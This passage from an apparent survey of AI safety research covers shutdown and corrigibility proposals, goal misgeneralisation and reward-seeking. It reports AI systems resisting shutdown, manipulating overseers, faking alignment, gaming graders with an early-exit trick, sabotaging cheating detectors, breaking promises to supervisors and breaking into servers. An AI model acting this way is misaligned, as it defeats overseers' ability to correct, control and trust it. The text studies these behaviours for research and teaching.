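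The break-in at Hugging Face most closely resembles the old arguments. Steve Omohundro's imaginary chess robot broke into other computers to help it play chess, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers to help them pass a test. Neither final goal was malicious. The comparison needs some caution, because OpenAI had asked the models to hack and had weakened their tendency to refuse. The test also had a definite end, and the models needed only its answers. That limit came from the task rather than the models' training. An agent rewarded for a company's profits every month would always have more reward to gain by cheating.

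## Agents that accept correction and shutdown

Designers rarely get a reward right at the first attempt, so they need to be able to stop a system and change it. This was easy with OpenAI's boat but would be hard with a paperclip maximiser, which would resist any change to its goal. Since about 2010, researchers have looked for ways to build a capable agent that has no reason to resist.

### Why paying an agent to shut down fails

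Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, called an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. They listed four minimum requirements:

- It tolerates attempts to change it or turn it off, and preferably helps.
- It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers.
- It repairs safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, or at least reports the fault.
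- It preserves people's ability to correct it when it modifies itself or builds other systems.

Simple programs do not resist correction or shutdown because they cannot devise ways to keep themselves running. Resistance becomes a problem when an agent can consider disabling its shutdown code or persuading its programmers not to press the shutdown button.

Soares and colleagues doubted that penalties for deception would help. An agent that benefits from misleading people has a reason to look for ways to do it that the programmers' definition of deception does not cover. They compared such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread, to counteract the heating coil. They wanted an agent with no incentive to mislead people.

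They studied a simple case, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent pursues its normal goal unless somebody presses the button, and it then receives a fixed payoff for shutting down. Suppose its normal work is worth 10 and people press the button half the time. For a cost of 1, the agent can either jam the button or trick someone into pressing it. Its expected values are:

| Payoff for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Jam the button | Trick someone into pressing it |
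| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 7 | 9 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 16 | 13 | 9 | 15 |

The agent has a reason to jam the button if the payoff is 4, and a reason to get it pressed if the payoff is 16. In the second case, it might deliberately do something harmful to alarm people into pressing it. Soares and colleagues proved that both problems arise in general. A payoff of 10 avoids them here, but only until the value of the agent's normal work changes. If that value rises to 20, jamming the button is worth 19 and leaving it alone is worth only 15.

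*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) proposes deliberately giving an AI a high payoff for being shut down, so that it wants to be. If such an AI worked out how to escape human control, it would switch itself off instead of harming anyone, and its developers would learn that it had become dangerous. Goldstein argues that the risk of manipulation is not so serious, since an AI that can reach its own off button can press it without manipulating anyone. But an AI that switches itself off at once is useless, and if developers withhold the button until the work is done, the AI again has a motive to manipulate people.

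The alternative is to keep the two outcomes equally attractive at all times. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined an AI kept in check by someone with a finger on a detonator. A very intelligent AI would try to take control of the detonator or the person, so Armstrong looked for a way to make it indifferent to the explosion. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the agent receives a correction on top of its payoff for shutting down:

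correction = expected value if nobody presses the button − expected payoff for shutting down if somebody does

The agent then expects the same total whether or not the button is pressed, so it will not give up anything to influence that. It also shuts down when someone presses the button. However, Soares and colleagues found two flaws in this approach.

An agent that is indifferent to being shut down has no reason to keep the shutdown system working. If it wrote software for the machines on a building site, it would not accept even the slightest inconvenience to make them obey a shutdown command, because the correction to its utility function compensates it for whatever happens when somebody presses the button.

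The agent also behaves as if nobody will ever press the button, which can lead it to arrange a press itself. Suppose a coin toss will bring it 10 for heads and nothing for tails. If it only watches the toss, its expected value is 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands on tails. The agent builds the arm because the button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value without a press is 10, and the correction guarantees it the same 10 after tails.

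Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about the button might remove the second flaw, but that the first would be harder to fix. They left the whole problem open. Even "shut down" is hard to define for an agent halfway through constructing a building, since stopping every machine at once could endanger people nearby.

### The off-switch game

In his debate with LeCun, Stuart Russell favoured a machine that is unsure what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, works out when such a machine would let a person switch it off. In the paper's model, a robot tries to do what is best for a person without knowing exactly what that is. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch, or it can switch itself off. It can also propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch.

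Suppose the robot thinks its action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the person knows the true value, the robot's options are worth:

act at once = 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

switch itself off = 0

wait for the person = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, because the person stops the action exactly when it would do harm. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could either help or do harm. When such a person switches the robot off, the robot learns that its action would have done harm. It would learn nothing about the action from being turned off by lightning, which stops good and bad plans alike, so it would have every reason to protect itself from lightning.

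People make mistakes, however. If the person chooses wrongly with probability e, a good action goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e:

wait for the person = 6 × (1 − e) − 4 × e = 6 − 10e

Waiting is better than acting at once only while e is below 0.4. A robot that is 95% sure its action is good expects 9 from acting and 9.5 − 10e from waiting, so it waits only if the person errs less than 5% of the time. In this example, the robot defers as long as the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A robot that is completely certain gains nothing by waiting, and any chance of human error gives it a reason to bypass the switch.

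People would sometimes want a robot to prevent its user from switching it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. Their formulas assume particular patterns in the robot's beliefs and in human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any pattern and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

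A robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants defers too much and makes poor use of its information, so designers cannot make it safe simply by making it uncertain about everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from, so it may be greatest in complicated jobs.

A more serious limit is that the robot may stop being uncertain. In the game, it can learn only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this matters, because a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know and then decide for itself.

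Soares and colleagues had already objected that an agent could be unsure of its goal and still resist correction if it was learning about the wrong thing. Suppose programmers tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction and leave it to find out what satisfies them. It might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and then resist when people try to stop it drugging them. The agent is unsure which drugs work better but certain of the instruction, so it does not treat the programmers' alarm as a sign that the instruction was wrong. Daniel Dewey's value learner has the same weakness, because it depends on a correct rule for what counts as evidence.

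### Learners that ignore interruptions

The agents in these arguments plan ahead and understand what a button does, but ordinary reinforcement learning (RL) can also produce an agent that avoids its off switch without understanding it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and a worker then has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward. This lowers the average reward for outdoor work to 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors. Its designers wanted to protect it from the rain, but accidentally taught it to avoid the more important job.

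Orseau and Armstrong wanted a learning agent that neither avoids interruptions nor seeks them. In their solution, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's actions rather than changing its surroundings, as if the agent had chosen to do something else. They call an agent safely interruptible if it ends up behaving as though nobody will interrupt it again, however often people have done so before.

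Whether an algorithm has this property depends on a detail of its learning rule. DeepMind's Atari player used a form of Q-learning, which bases its targets on the *best* next action. A similar algorithm called Sarsa uses the next action that the agent *actually* takes. Suppose the best next action is worth 10, the discount factor is 0.9, and people interrupt the agent half the time, leaving it with nothing. The average targets are:

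Q-learning: 0.9 × 10 = 9

Sarsa: 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0) = 4.5

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible if it still gets to try everything often enough. This means that it does not learn to avoid places where people interrupt it. Sarsa does learn to avoid them, unless it updates its estimates using the action it would have chosen without the interruption. Orseau and Armstrong also proved that an ideal learner with unlimited computing power can be safely interruptible in any predictable, computable world. That learner is a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist shutdown.

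The counterexample is limited because it assumes that the designers have chosen the right reward and that the interruption mechanism is part of the agent's own program. An agent that behaves as if nobody will interrupt it has no reason to maintain that mechanism, like the indifferent agent on the building site. It also does not prepare for interruptions, although Orseau and Armstrong thought that a robot that people stop every night at 2 a.m. should put its work in order first, which may need a completely different solution. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the definition is also hard to extend to groups, because agents can learn from one another's interruptions.

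*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended the analysis to other algorithms. Those that score a policy only by the total reward it collects, such as evolution strategies, give agents an incentive to avoid interruption. They may produce agents that steer towards places without oversight, or favour a network that only looks harmless to an inspector. Developers can therefore avoid teaching an agent to resist interruption by choosing a suitable algorithm, but the usual choice for language models may not be suitable. *AI Safety Gridworlds* lists policy-gradient methods, the family used to train DeepSeek's R1, among those that are not safely interruptible without modification.

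### Shutdown and side effects in a gridworld

In 2017, DeepMind tested some of these predictions in gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. In the off-switch environment, the agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step. The direct route passes through a square where the agent has a 50% chance of being stopped until the 100-step limit. A longer route goes over a button that disables the interruption.

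DeepMind trained two standard algorithms for a million steps each. A2C, a policy-gradient method, learned to take the detour and press the button. Rainbow, a descendant of the Atari player, ignored the interruptions, as Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicted. To get this result, the researchers had to change Rainbow's code so that it learned from the action the interruption forced on it instead of the one it had proposed.

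A2C's behaviour is a real but very modest example of an agent disabling its off switch to get more reward. A2C had no concept of shutdown and found the button by trial and error, over many rounds in which people could have noticed and stopped the training.

The environment for side effects contains a box that blocks the way to the goal. On the quickest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner and can never move it back. On a slightly longer route, it pushes the box somewhere it can be moved back from. The reward does not depend on the box's position, and both algorithms learned to ignore whether they could move it back. Designers could penalise any difference from what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, but the agent might then undo its own useful work to restore that outcome.

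Another environment tests whether an agent behaves well when nobody is watching. A supervisor is present half the time, and the agent loses 30 points for taking a shortcut only when the supervisor is there. Both algorithms learned to take the shortcut only when the supervisor was away. The agents were following a reward that differed between the two cases, although their behaviour resembles deceit.

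DeepMind used a flask of whisky to show a drawback of Rainbow's indifference to interruptions. Drinking the whisky earns the agent 5 points but makes it move at random 90% of the time, so it struggles to reach a gold coin worth 50. Rainbow drank the whisky because it valued its position afterwards as if it could still walk straight to the gold. When DeepMind gave Rainbow Sarsa's learning rule, it left the whisky alone. Langlois and Everitt confirm that a learner which ignores people overriding its actions will also ignore damage that has the same effect.

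### Something milder than a maximiser

A different approach is to build an agent that does not maximise in the first place. Asking only for a good enough plan does not rule out drastic ones. In 2015 Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed the quantiliser, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. It works as follows:

1. Start with a base distribution, a list of possible actions weighted by, for example, how likely a person would be to take them.
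2. Rank the actions by how well they serve the stated goal.
3. Choose at random from the top part of the list, such as the best 1%, keeping the original weights.

Suppose one in a million of the plans a person might choose would cause a disaster, and that these plans score highest on the stated goal. A maximiser always picks one of them. A quantiliser that picks at random from the top 1% does so about once in 10,000 choices, because the top 1% of a million plans contains 10,000. In general, the expected harm from choosing this way is at most 100 times that of the base distribution, or at most ten times if the quantiliser uses the top 10%. This limit holds even if the designers do not know which plans are harmful.

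This guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. It is also weaker for an agent that makes many decisions. If each choice has a one in 10,000 chance of disaster, 1,000 independent choices give about a 10% chance of at least one. A quantiliser is also unlikely to find a brilliant plan that no person would try, and finding such plans may be the reason for building a superintelligence.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested the idea on three simulated tasks with faulty rewards. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward. An ordinary RL agent leaned so far that it fell over. The quantilisers learned from thousands of human attempts, imitating only those that scored best on the faulty reward.

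In all three tasks, the quantilisers did better by the true measure than agents that maximised the faulty reward. Imitating all the human attempts worked somewhat better than quantilisers in two of the tasks, but the strictest quantiliser, which used only the top 1%, clearly beat imitation in the hopping task. Carey also showed that the mathematical guarantee applies only if there is a limit to how much better an action can be than the stated reward suggests. Only a pinball game met that condition, and quantilisers did not do best there. The experiments support staying close to human behaviour more clearly than they support using quantilisers.

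### Agents with no opinion about when they stop

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains that the philosopher Elliott Thornley returned to the shutdown button in 2024, making six assumptions about an agent's preferences and choices. Two of these are that the agent's preferences are not circular, and that it cares only about the likely results of its actions, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Under these assumptions, an agent will prevent its shutdown if it expects to do more good by staying on, and will cause its shutdown if it expects to do better by stopping.

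Thornley proposes an agent with incomplete preferences, which compares outcomes only if they involve shutting down at the same time. It would rather make ten paperclips than five before a shutdown at noon. But it has no preference between making five before a noon shutdown and 100 before a midnight one, so it has no reason to use resources to delay the shutdown. An agent that valued those two outcomes equally would instead switch to whichever one offered an extra paperclip. Thornley and colleagues have suggested training agents to choose at random between shorter and longer runs. The proposal avoids the balancing problem that made fixed payoffs fail, but its value depends on whether training can give a powerful system such unusual preferences and keep them in place.

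*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines incomplete preferences with the uncertainty of the off-switch game. It also argues that respecting shutdown must matter infinitely more to the agent than any task, because a finite penalty for evading shutdown fails once the task is valuable enough. But Soares and colleagues had warned that an agent that must protect its shutdown system above all else might waste resources checking it repeatedly, for the same reason that the paperclip maximiser recounts its paperclips.

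A good goal may not solve the problem either. *The Veto Variable* argues that people's power to override an agent is always a disadvantage to an agent that is sure of its goal and its own competence. An agent that cares about human welfare would not exterminate people, but it might still manipulate the few who can switch it off. If it values the welfare of a billion people equally and ten of them control the switch, even making those ten as badly off as possible would reduce the total by only about one part in 100 million. The argument fails if the agent expects to make mistakes that its overseers would catch, since it then has a reason to keep them in charge. It also does not apply to Thornley's agents, whose preferences do not fit on a single scale.

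*The Veto Variable* leaves open whether today's leading models count shutdown as a bad outcome. Some of them have resisted shutdown in tests when they had unfinished tasks. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) interprets this as the models persisting with their tasks and treating human intervention as one more obstacle. An agent that valued its own survival might behave the same way, so the resistance alone does not show which explanation is right.

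Regulators may have to act before anyone knows how to build agents that reliably accept shutdown. *The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that qualities that make an agent useful, such as patience and the ability to tell good options from bad, can strengthen its incentive to interfere with its shutdown button. It therefore recommends permissions that limit what an agent can do, and outside controls that work without its cooperation. Soares and colleagues thought it unwise to rely on such controls, because a machine smarter than its makers might find a way around limits that seemed very solid to them. OpenAI's models got around their limits on a small scale when they broke into Hugging Face.

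## The goals that training actually produces

Every design for an agent that accepts shutdown assumes that developers can choose what the agent prefers. In reinforcement learning (RL), they choose only the reward, and the system's preferences, if it has any, are a by-product of training it to get more reward. Those preferences might be for what the designers intended, for reward itself, or for something that only accompanied reward during training.

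Arguments about this often mix up three claims:

- Selection: training makes behaviour that scored well more common.
- Goal pursuit: the trained system represents some outcome and chooses actions because they lead to it.
- Reward-seeking: the outcome it pursues is reward itself, or the approval of whatever gives the reward.

Suppose a chess program learns to castle early. If it does so only because it tended to win games in which it castled early, the habit is a result of selection. If it castles because it foresees a safer king and a better chance of winning, it is pursuing a goal. If it would rather edit the file that records the results, it is seeking reward. None of these cases requires the program to have feelings. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, for example, uses "motivations" to mean features inside a network that guide its behaviour, not felt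 desires.

### Optimisers inside the policy

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues described the gap between selection and goal pursuit in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call a system an optimiser if it searches through plans or actions for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in, but it is not an optimiser because it does no searching. RL training is an optimiser because it searches for network weights that earn more reward. The network it finds may be a collection of useful habits that does no searching, or it may do some searching of its own. If it does, the objective inside the network may differ from the one used in training.

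Their main precedent is evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, and it produced people, who plan ahead but mostly care about things other than spreading their genes, and who use contraception.

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is right. Suppose developers train an agent on 1,000 mazes and reward it for reaching the exit, which is always a green door. An agent that looks for exits and an agent that looks for green doors both score 1 on every maze. The one that training produces depends on which goal is easier for the network to learn. If the exit is blue in 20 of the mazes, and the only green door in those mazes leads to a dead end, the agent that looks for green doors averages 0.98, so training pushes slightly against it.

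This is close to Yudkowsky's reading of the paperclip story, and the 2019 paper gave the problem its usual name, inner alignment. But Yudkowsky imagined a random goal. A goal that survives training must have led to high scores, so it probably has something to do with the task, as even an odd goal like seeking green doors does.

Hubinger and colleagues also described a worse case, deceptive alignment. A learned optimiser might understand that it is in training, care about what happens afterwards, and expect training to end. Like Bostrom's machine, it would then have reason to protect its goal, which it could do by behaving as its trainers wish until they stop changing it. Good scores would no longer distinguish it from a system with the intended goal.

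The paper contains no experiments. It shows that selecting for a goal does not guarantee a system with that goal, but it offers only informal reasons to expect trained networks to become optimisers. One is that search is useful when tasks vary, because no list of fixed habits covers them all.

### A coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues tested the simpler half of this argument in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They used CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts at the left of a level, gets past obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. They trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels generated by a program, always with the coin at the far right. After training, they moved the coin to random places.

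The agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Sometimes they hit the coin by accident. When the researchers also moved the coin in some of the training levels, agents missed it less often, and the more varied the training was, the better they did.

In another of their games, agents collected keys and used them to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. Keys were scarce in training, so picking up every key was a good habit. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agents kept collecting keys they didn't need.

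These failures differ from OpenAI's boat race, where the reward was flawed. In CoinRun the reward was exactly what the designers wanted, so writing it more carefully would not have helped. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

It is less clear whether the agent had a goal at all. "Reach the right-hand wall" describes what it did, but so does "keep moving right and jump when something is in the way". If its path were blocked, only an agent trying to reach the wall would turn back and look for another route. CoinRun is therefore strong evidence of selection but only suggestive evidence of goal pursuit. It is weak evidence against reward-seeking, because although the agent ran past the coin that would have earned it reward, nothing in its training had shown that the coin mattered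 and the wall did not.

### Turner's argument that reward is not the target

Alexander Turner, whose theorem on power-seeking concerns policies that are optimal for a reward, argued in 2022 that trained agents are generally not like that. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, he denied that RL agents will by default come to value reward above other things. His reason is what reward does in training. In policy-gradient methods, the family used for most language models, each action changes the weights roughly as follows:

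change in weights = step size × advantage × direction that makes the action more likely

The advantage measures how much better the result was than expected. Reward affects only the size and sign of the change to the network. In the usual set-up, the network never receives reward as an input, whereas AIXI does and plans to get more of it. Turner compared reward to a chisel that shapes the network's thinking.

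He gave the example of a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments the robot is processing rubbish and bins, so training strengthens habits such as grabbing rubbish when it sees some. Suppose the robot later learns that the button exists and considers pressing it. Its training hasn't strengthened plans about the button, so it has no particular reason to press it. It might even avoid the button, because pressing it would change its future behaviour.

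Much earlier writing went from "RL selects for reward" to "the agent wants reward" without explaining how the agent came to want it. The argument makes that explanation necessary. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) are much more worried about reward-seeking than Turner was, but they accept this point in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They grant that a model can reliably earn high reward without representing reward at all, and they do not count such a model as a reward-seeker.

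The best reply is that plans about reward may turn up during training, and once they do, training can strengthen them like any others. The rubbish robot starts out knowing nothing about buttons, but a language model has read about graders, test suites and RL before its first reward. Suppose it thinks about its grader in one attempt out of 1,000, and that those attempts succeed 90% of the time while the others succeed 50%. If each round of training makes both kinds of attempt more common in proportion to their success, the odds of thinking about the grader grow by a factor of 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8 per round. After 12 rounds, the model thinks about its grader in more than half of all attempts. If it never has the thought during training, that share stays at zero, however much the thought would have helped.

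So a lot depends on exploration, meaning what a system happens to try. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* mainly argues this point, since reward can only evaluate the motivations that a model brings to its attempts. Turner's argument still holds as a claim that training with reward does not automatically produce reward-seeking. Experiments are needed to find out whether present training does produce it.

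### Misconduct that grew out of cheating

In November 2025 MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, an Anthropic experiment on what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They gave a pretrained model further text that described ways of cheating on programming tests. They then trained it with RL on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training runs, chosen because they could be cheated on. One trick was to make the program exit early with a code that the grader counted as passing every test.

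The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, its behaviour worsened on tests unrelated to getting code accepted. It reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with imaginary criminals and tried to avoid monitoring. When the researchers asked about its goals, half of its responses contained reasoning about pretending to be aligned. They also asked it to work on code that would help detect cheating, for a project like their own. It tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time, and the detectors it produced were only 65% as effective as those of an ordinary model.

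No one had rewarded any of this. Anthropic's explanation is that the model learns in pretraining to associate cheating with other bad conduct, so when it learns to cheat, it becomes more like the sort of character who cheats. A further result supports this. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks, it cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its wider misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. The rewarded actions were much the same, so the difference must have come from what cheating meant in context. Researchers call giving the model such instructions inoculation prompting. Højmark and colleagues describe it as a partial remedy that can still generalise badly.

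Ordinary safety training with human feedback made the model behave well in conversations that resembled the training, but the model still misbehaved in tasks where it acted as an agent.

The experiment shows that the effects of selection can spread well beyond the behaviour that earned reward. It does not show how often this happens in normal training, because the researchers made cheating easy to discover by supplying the descriptions and choosing weak tasks. Some of the results look like goal pursuit, since sabotaging a detector would help a model keep cheating. The results fit reward-seeking less well, because helping a criminal earned the model no reward. A model pursuing only a high score would also have had no obvious reason to behave better after being told that cheating was allowed.

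### Changing what o3 believed about its grader

When the grader rewards what the developers intended, a model that tries to please the grader behaves the same way as one that tries to do what its developers intend. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, distinguished the two by changing what models believed about the grader.

Capable models may recognise a test if the prompt states the grader's preference. One model reasoned that it should side with users because the graders would reward that. The researchers therefore instilled the beliefs through further training. For each belief, an AI wrote roughly 4,600 documents, such as blog posts, memos and news articles, set in a world where the belief was true. The documents described what people and graders preferred but never how AI models behaved, so a model could not simply copy the behaviour.

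Most of the beliefs concerned harmless points of programming style, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks. The researchers trained two copies of each model. In one copy's documents, the OpenAI grader preferred double quotes and users preferred single quotes. In the other's, the preferences were reversed. They then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and compared them:

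gap = rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them − rate when users prefer them

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. For instance, rates of 70% and 30% would give a gap of 40 percentage points.

The grader's preferences must conflict with the user's. In early trials that gave only one preference at a time, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law required a certain style. It inferred that the leadership supported the law, so it adopted the style. Similarly, a helpful model given only a grader's preference might assume that users share it.

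To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified whom each version was trained to please, except that the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training of that version, and the original model already leaned towards the grader.

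They then studied four snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3. The run was for capabilities only, with no safety training, so the snapshots are not the o3 that the public used. They trained 36 copies of each snapshot, one for each combination of three points of style, six pairs of authorities and two directions of preference. The authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, invented EU laws about code.

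On average across 14 sets of programming tasks, later snapshots sided more with the grader against each of the other three. The gaps changed comparatively little when the grader was not involved, as when users disagreed with OpenAI's leadership. This is the most convincing part of the result, because a general improvement at learning from documents should have widened every gap. The shift toward the grader was clear on short Python problems and on a task about promises, but results were mixed on two others.

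### Honesty that depended on the grader

The researchers next planted beliefs about honesty. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewarded honesty, while the leadership demanded finishing the task at all costs. In the test, the model was asked to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, which it then needed to finish the job.

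| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one transcript, the late snapshot wrote that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a serious failure, and then that its own answers are usually graded on whether the tests pass. It described its plan as explicit deception and carried it out. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

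The late snapshot broke its promise about as often before it saw any of the documents as after it learned from them that the grader rewarded completion, so that belief did not cause its dishonesty. When it learned instead that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise nine times out of ten. Its honesty then lasts only as long as it believes that something is checking, though one could still take the result as good news, since the model responds to a grader that rewards the right thing.

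Højmark and colleagues also examined models that Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had trained to cheat by altering the files that tested their code. On one point of style, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that cheated. In Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned the cheats these models had learned, so the change suggests a broader interest in pleasing graders, not just a few tricks.

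### How far the o3 result reaches

The o3 result comes from one training run of one family of models, and mostly from short programming tasks. Planting beliefs may also have unintended effects on a model, although these would not easily explain why the grader's influence in particular grew.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) independently tried to repeat the finding on another model, Olmo 3, and found no such effect. Olmo 3's developers have published versions from before and after RL with checkable rewards, which vigji used for the test. This was a project for a training course, and a negative result with this method is hard to interpret because Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training many times before they got reliable results. Olmo may also have had too little RL for the effect to appear. The simplest reading is that RL does not always produce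 reward-seeking, or at least not with the amount of RL that an open laboratory can afford.

Other evidence comes from reading what models write and from looking inside them. OpenAI uses the term metagaming for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the story a task presents. Højmark and colleagues report that such reasoning increased over the same o3 run. In tests designed to bring it out, two of the snapshots reasoned openly about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts. In one transcript, which the researchers picked because it was striking, a user asked for an odd number but attached data showed that the grader rewarded even ones. The model disregarded the user's request.

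Written reasoning can mislead, since a model may think about its grader without acting on the thought, or act on it without writing anything down. Højmark and colleagues therefore also cite Anthropic's work on the internal activity of its models. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor found signs that the model was aware of a grader in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This directly answers part of Turner's argument, because it shows that at least one trained network represents its grader and that the representation helps it score.

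These results are much stronger evidence that language models pursue goals than CoinRun is for game-playing agents, because o3's snapshots changed their actions to fit new beliefs about what those actions would achieve. They are also evidence of reward-seeking, in the limited sense that beliefs about the grader often influenced the snapshots more than beliefs about what users or developers wanted. They do not show that the grader's approval was the strongest influence on o3, because the researchers compared it with only three others and left out, for example, the written rules that OpenAI publishes for its models.

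### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

In CoinRun, moving the coin around during training fixed the problem. Running to the right no longer reliably earned the reward, so agents learned to look for the coin. Varied training may have the opposite effect on reward-seeking. Whatever the task, a model earns reward by pleasing the grader, because the grader gives the reward. Adding more kinds of task therefore never teaches the model that pleasing the grader was the wrong goal, and may strengthen that goal.

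*Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to explore when reward does become the target. It compares reward-seeking, which involves reasoning about reward, with behaviour that earns high reward without considering it. As an invented example, suppose a training run has enough computing power to double the odds of a habit 20 times, and each task has its own trick that starts out 100 times as likely as reward-seeking. If the run uses only one task, the odds of both habits double 20 times and the trick keeps its lead. If the run spreads the same effort over ten tasks, the odds of each trick double only twice, but reward-seeking works on every task, so its odds still double 20 times. Reward-seeking gains a factor of 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, on each trick and ends up about 2,600 times as likely.

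In the model that *Physics of RL* describes, reward-seeking can win even if it starts out very rare, as long as training is varied enough. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line when both scales are logarithmic, which means that

variety needed ≈ constant ÷ (initial probability of reward-seeking)ᵏ

If k were 1, a model ten times less inclined to think about reward would need ten times as many kinds of task before reward-seeking took over.

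Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. A trait is something that a model does in a certain share of its attempts, such as reasoning about its grader. The framework describes mathematically the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can measure them. Van der Weij and colleagues say that qualitative arguments currently dominate the subject. They tested the framework on several training set-ups and models. Measurements like these could help to check the hypothesis in *Physics of RL* that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

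The hypothesis matters because companies are buying ever more kinds of task for their models. But other general strategies also help in many environments, including arithmetic and doing what the user asks, which is the strategy developers want. Pleasing the grader beats following instructions only on tasks where the grader rewards something else. Suppose following instructions succeeds on 60% of tasks, and 1% of tasks have a loophole that lets a reward-seeker succeed every time. The reward-seeker then averages 60.4%, an advantage of 0.4 percentage points. Even a small advantage can add up over a long run, so fixing loopholes should help, but it may not remove reward-seeking that has already developed. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model which correctly predicts what its grader will reward scores well, so training has nothing to penalise.

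The simple model and the framework are both about selection. They may help explain why reward-seeking spreads once a model starts to show it, but they are not evidence that any particular model seeks reward. Their value will depend on whether they can predict the outcome of a large training run, including a negative result such as the one for Olmo.

### Reward and nearby goals

Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. For example, a model might please its grader to avoid being changed, which Hubinger and colleagues described as deceptive alignment. The two kinds of model would look the same in the o3 experiment, because both change their behaviour when the grader's preferences change.

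Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several other goals close to reward are at least as plausible. A classic reward-seeker aims for a high reward in the current episode, the task it is working on. Another model might aim to have training strengthen its present behaviour, or to have developers choose it for release. All of these goals lead to high scores in training, so selecting for high scores does little to favour one over another.

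These differences affect how dangerous a model would be. Like the short-sighted agent in Michael Cohen's argument, a model whose goals concern only the current episode has little to gain from a long plan to seize control. It might cheat on a test and lie about it, but it would have no aims beyond that episode. A model that aims to influence what happens after training has a reason to plan ahead and hide its goals. The experiments on o3 measured how much the grader's wishes affected the model during a task, but they cannot show which of these goals, if any, produced the result.

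## Whether the fear applies to language models

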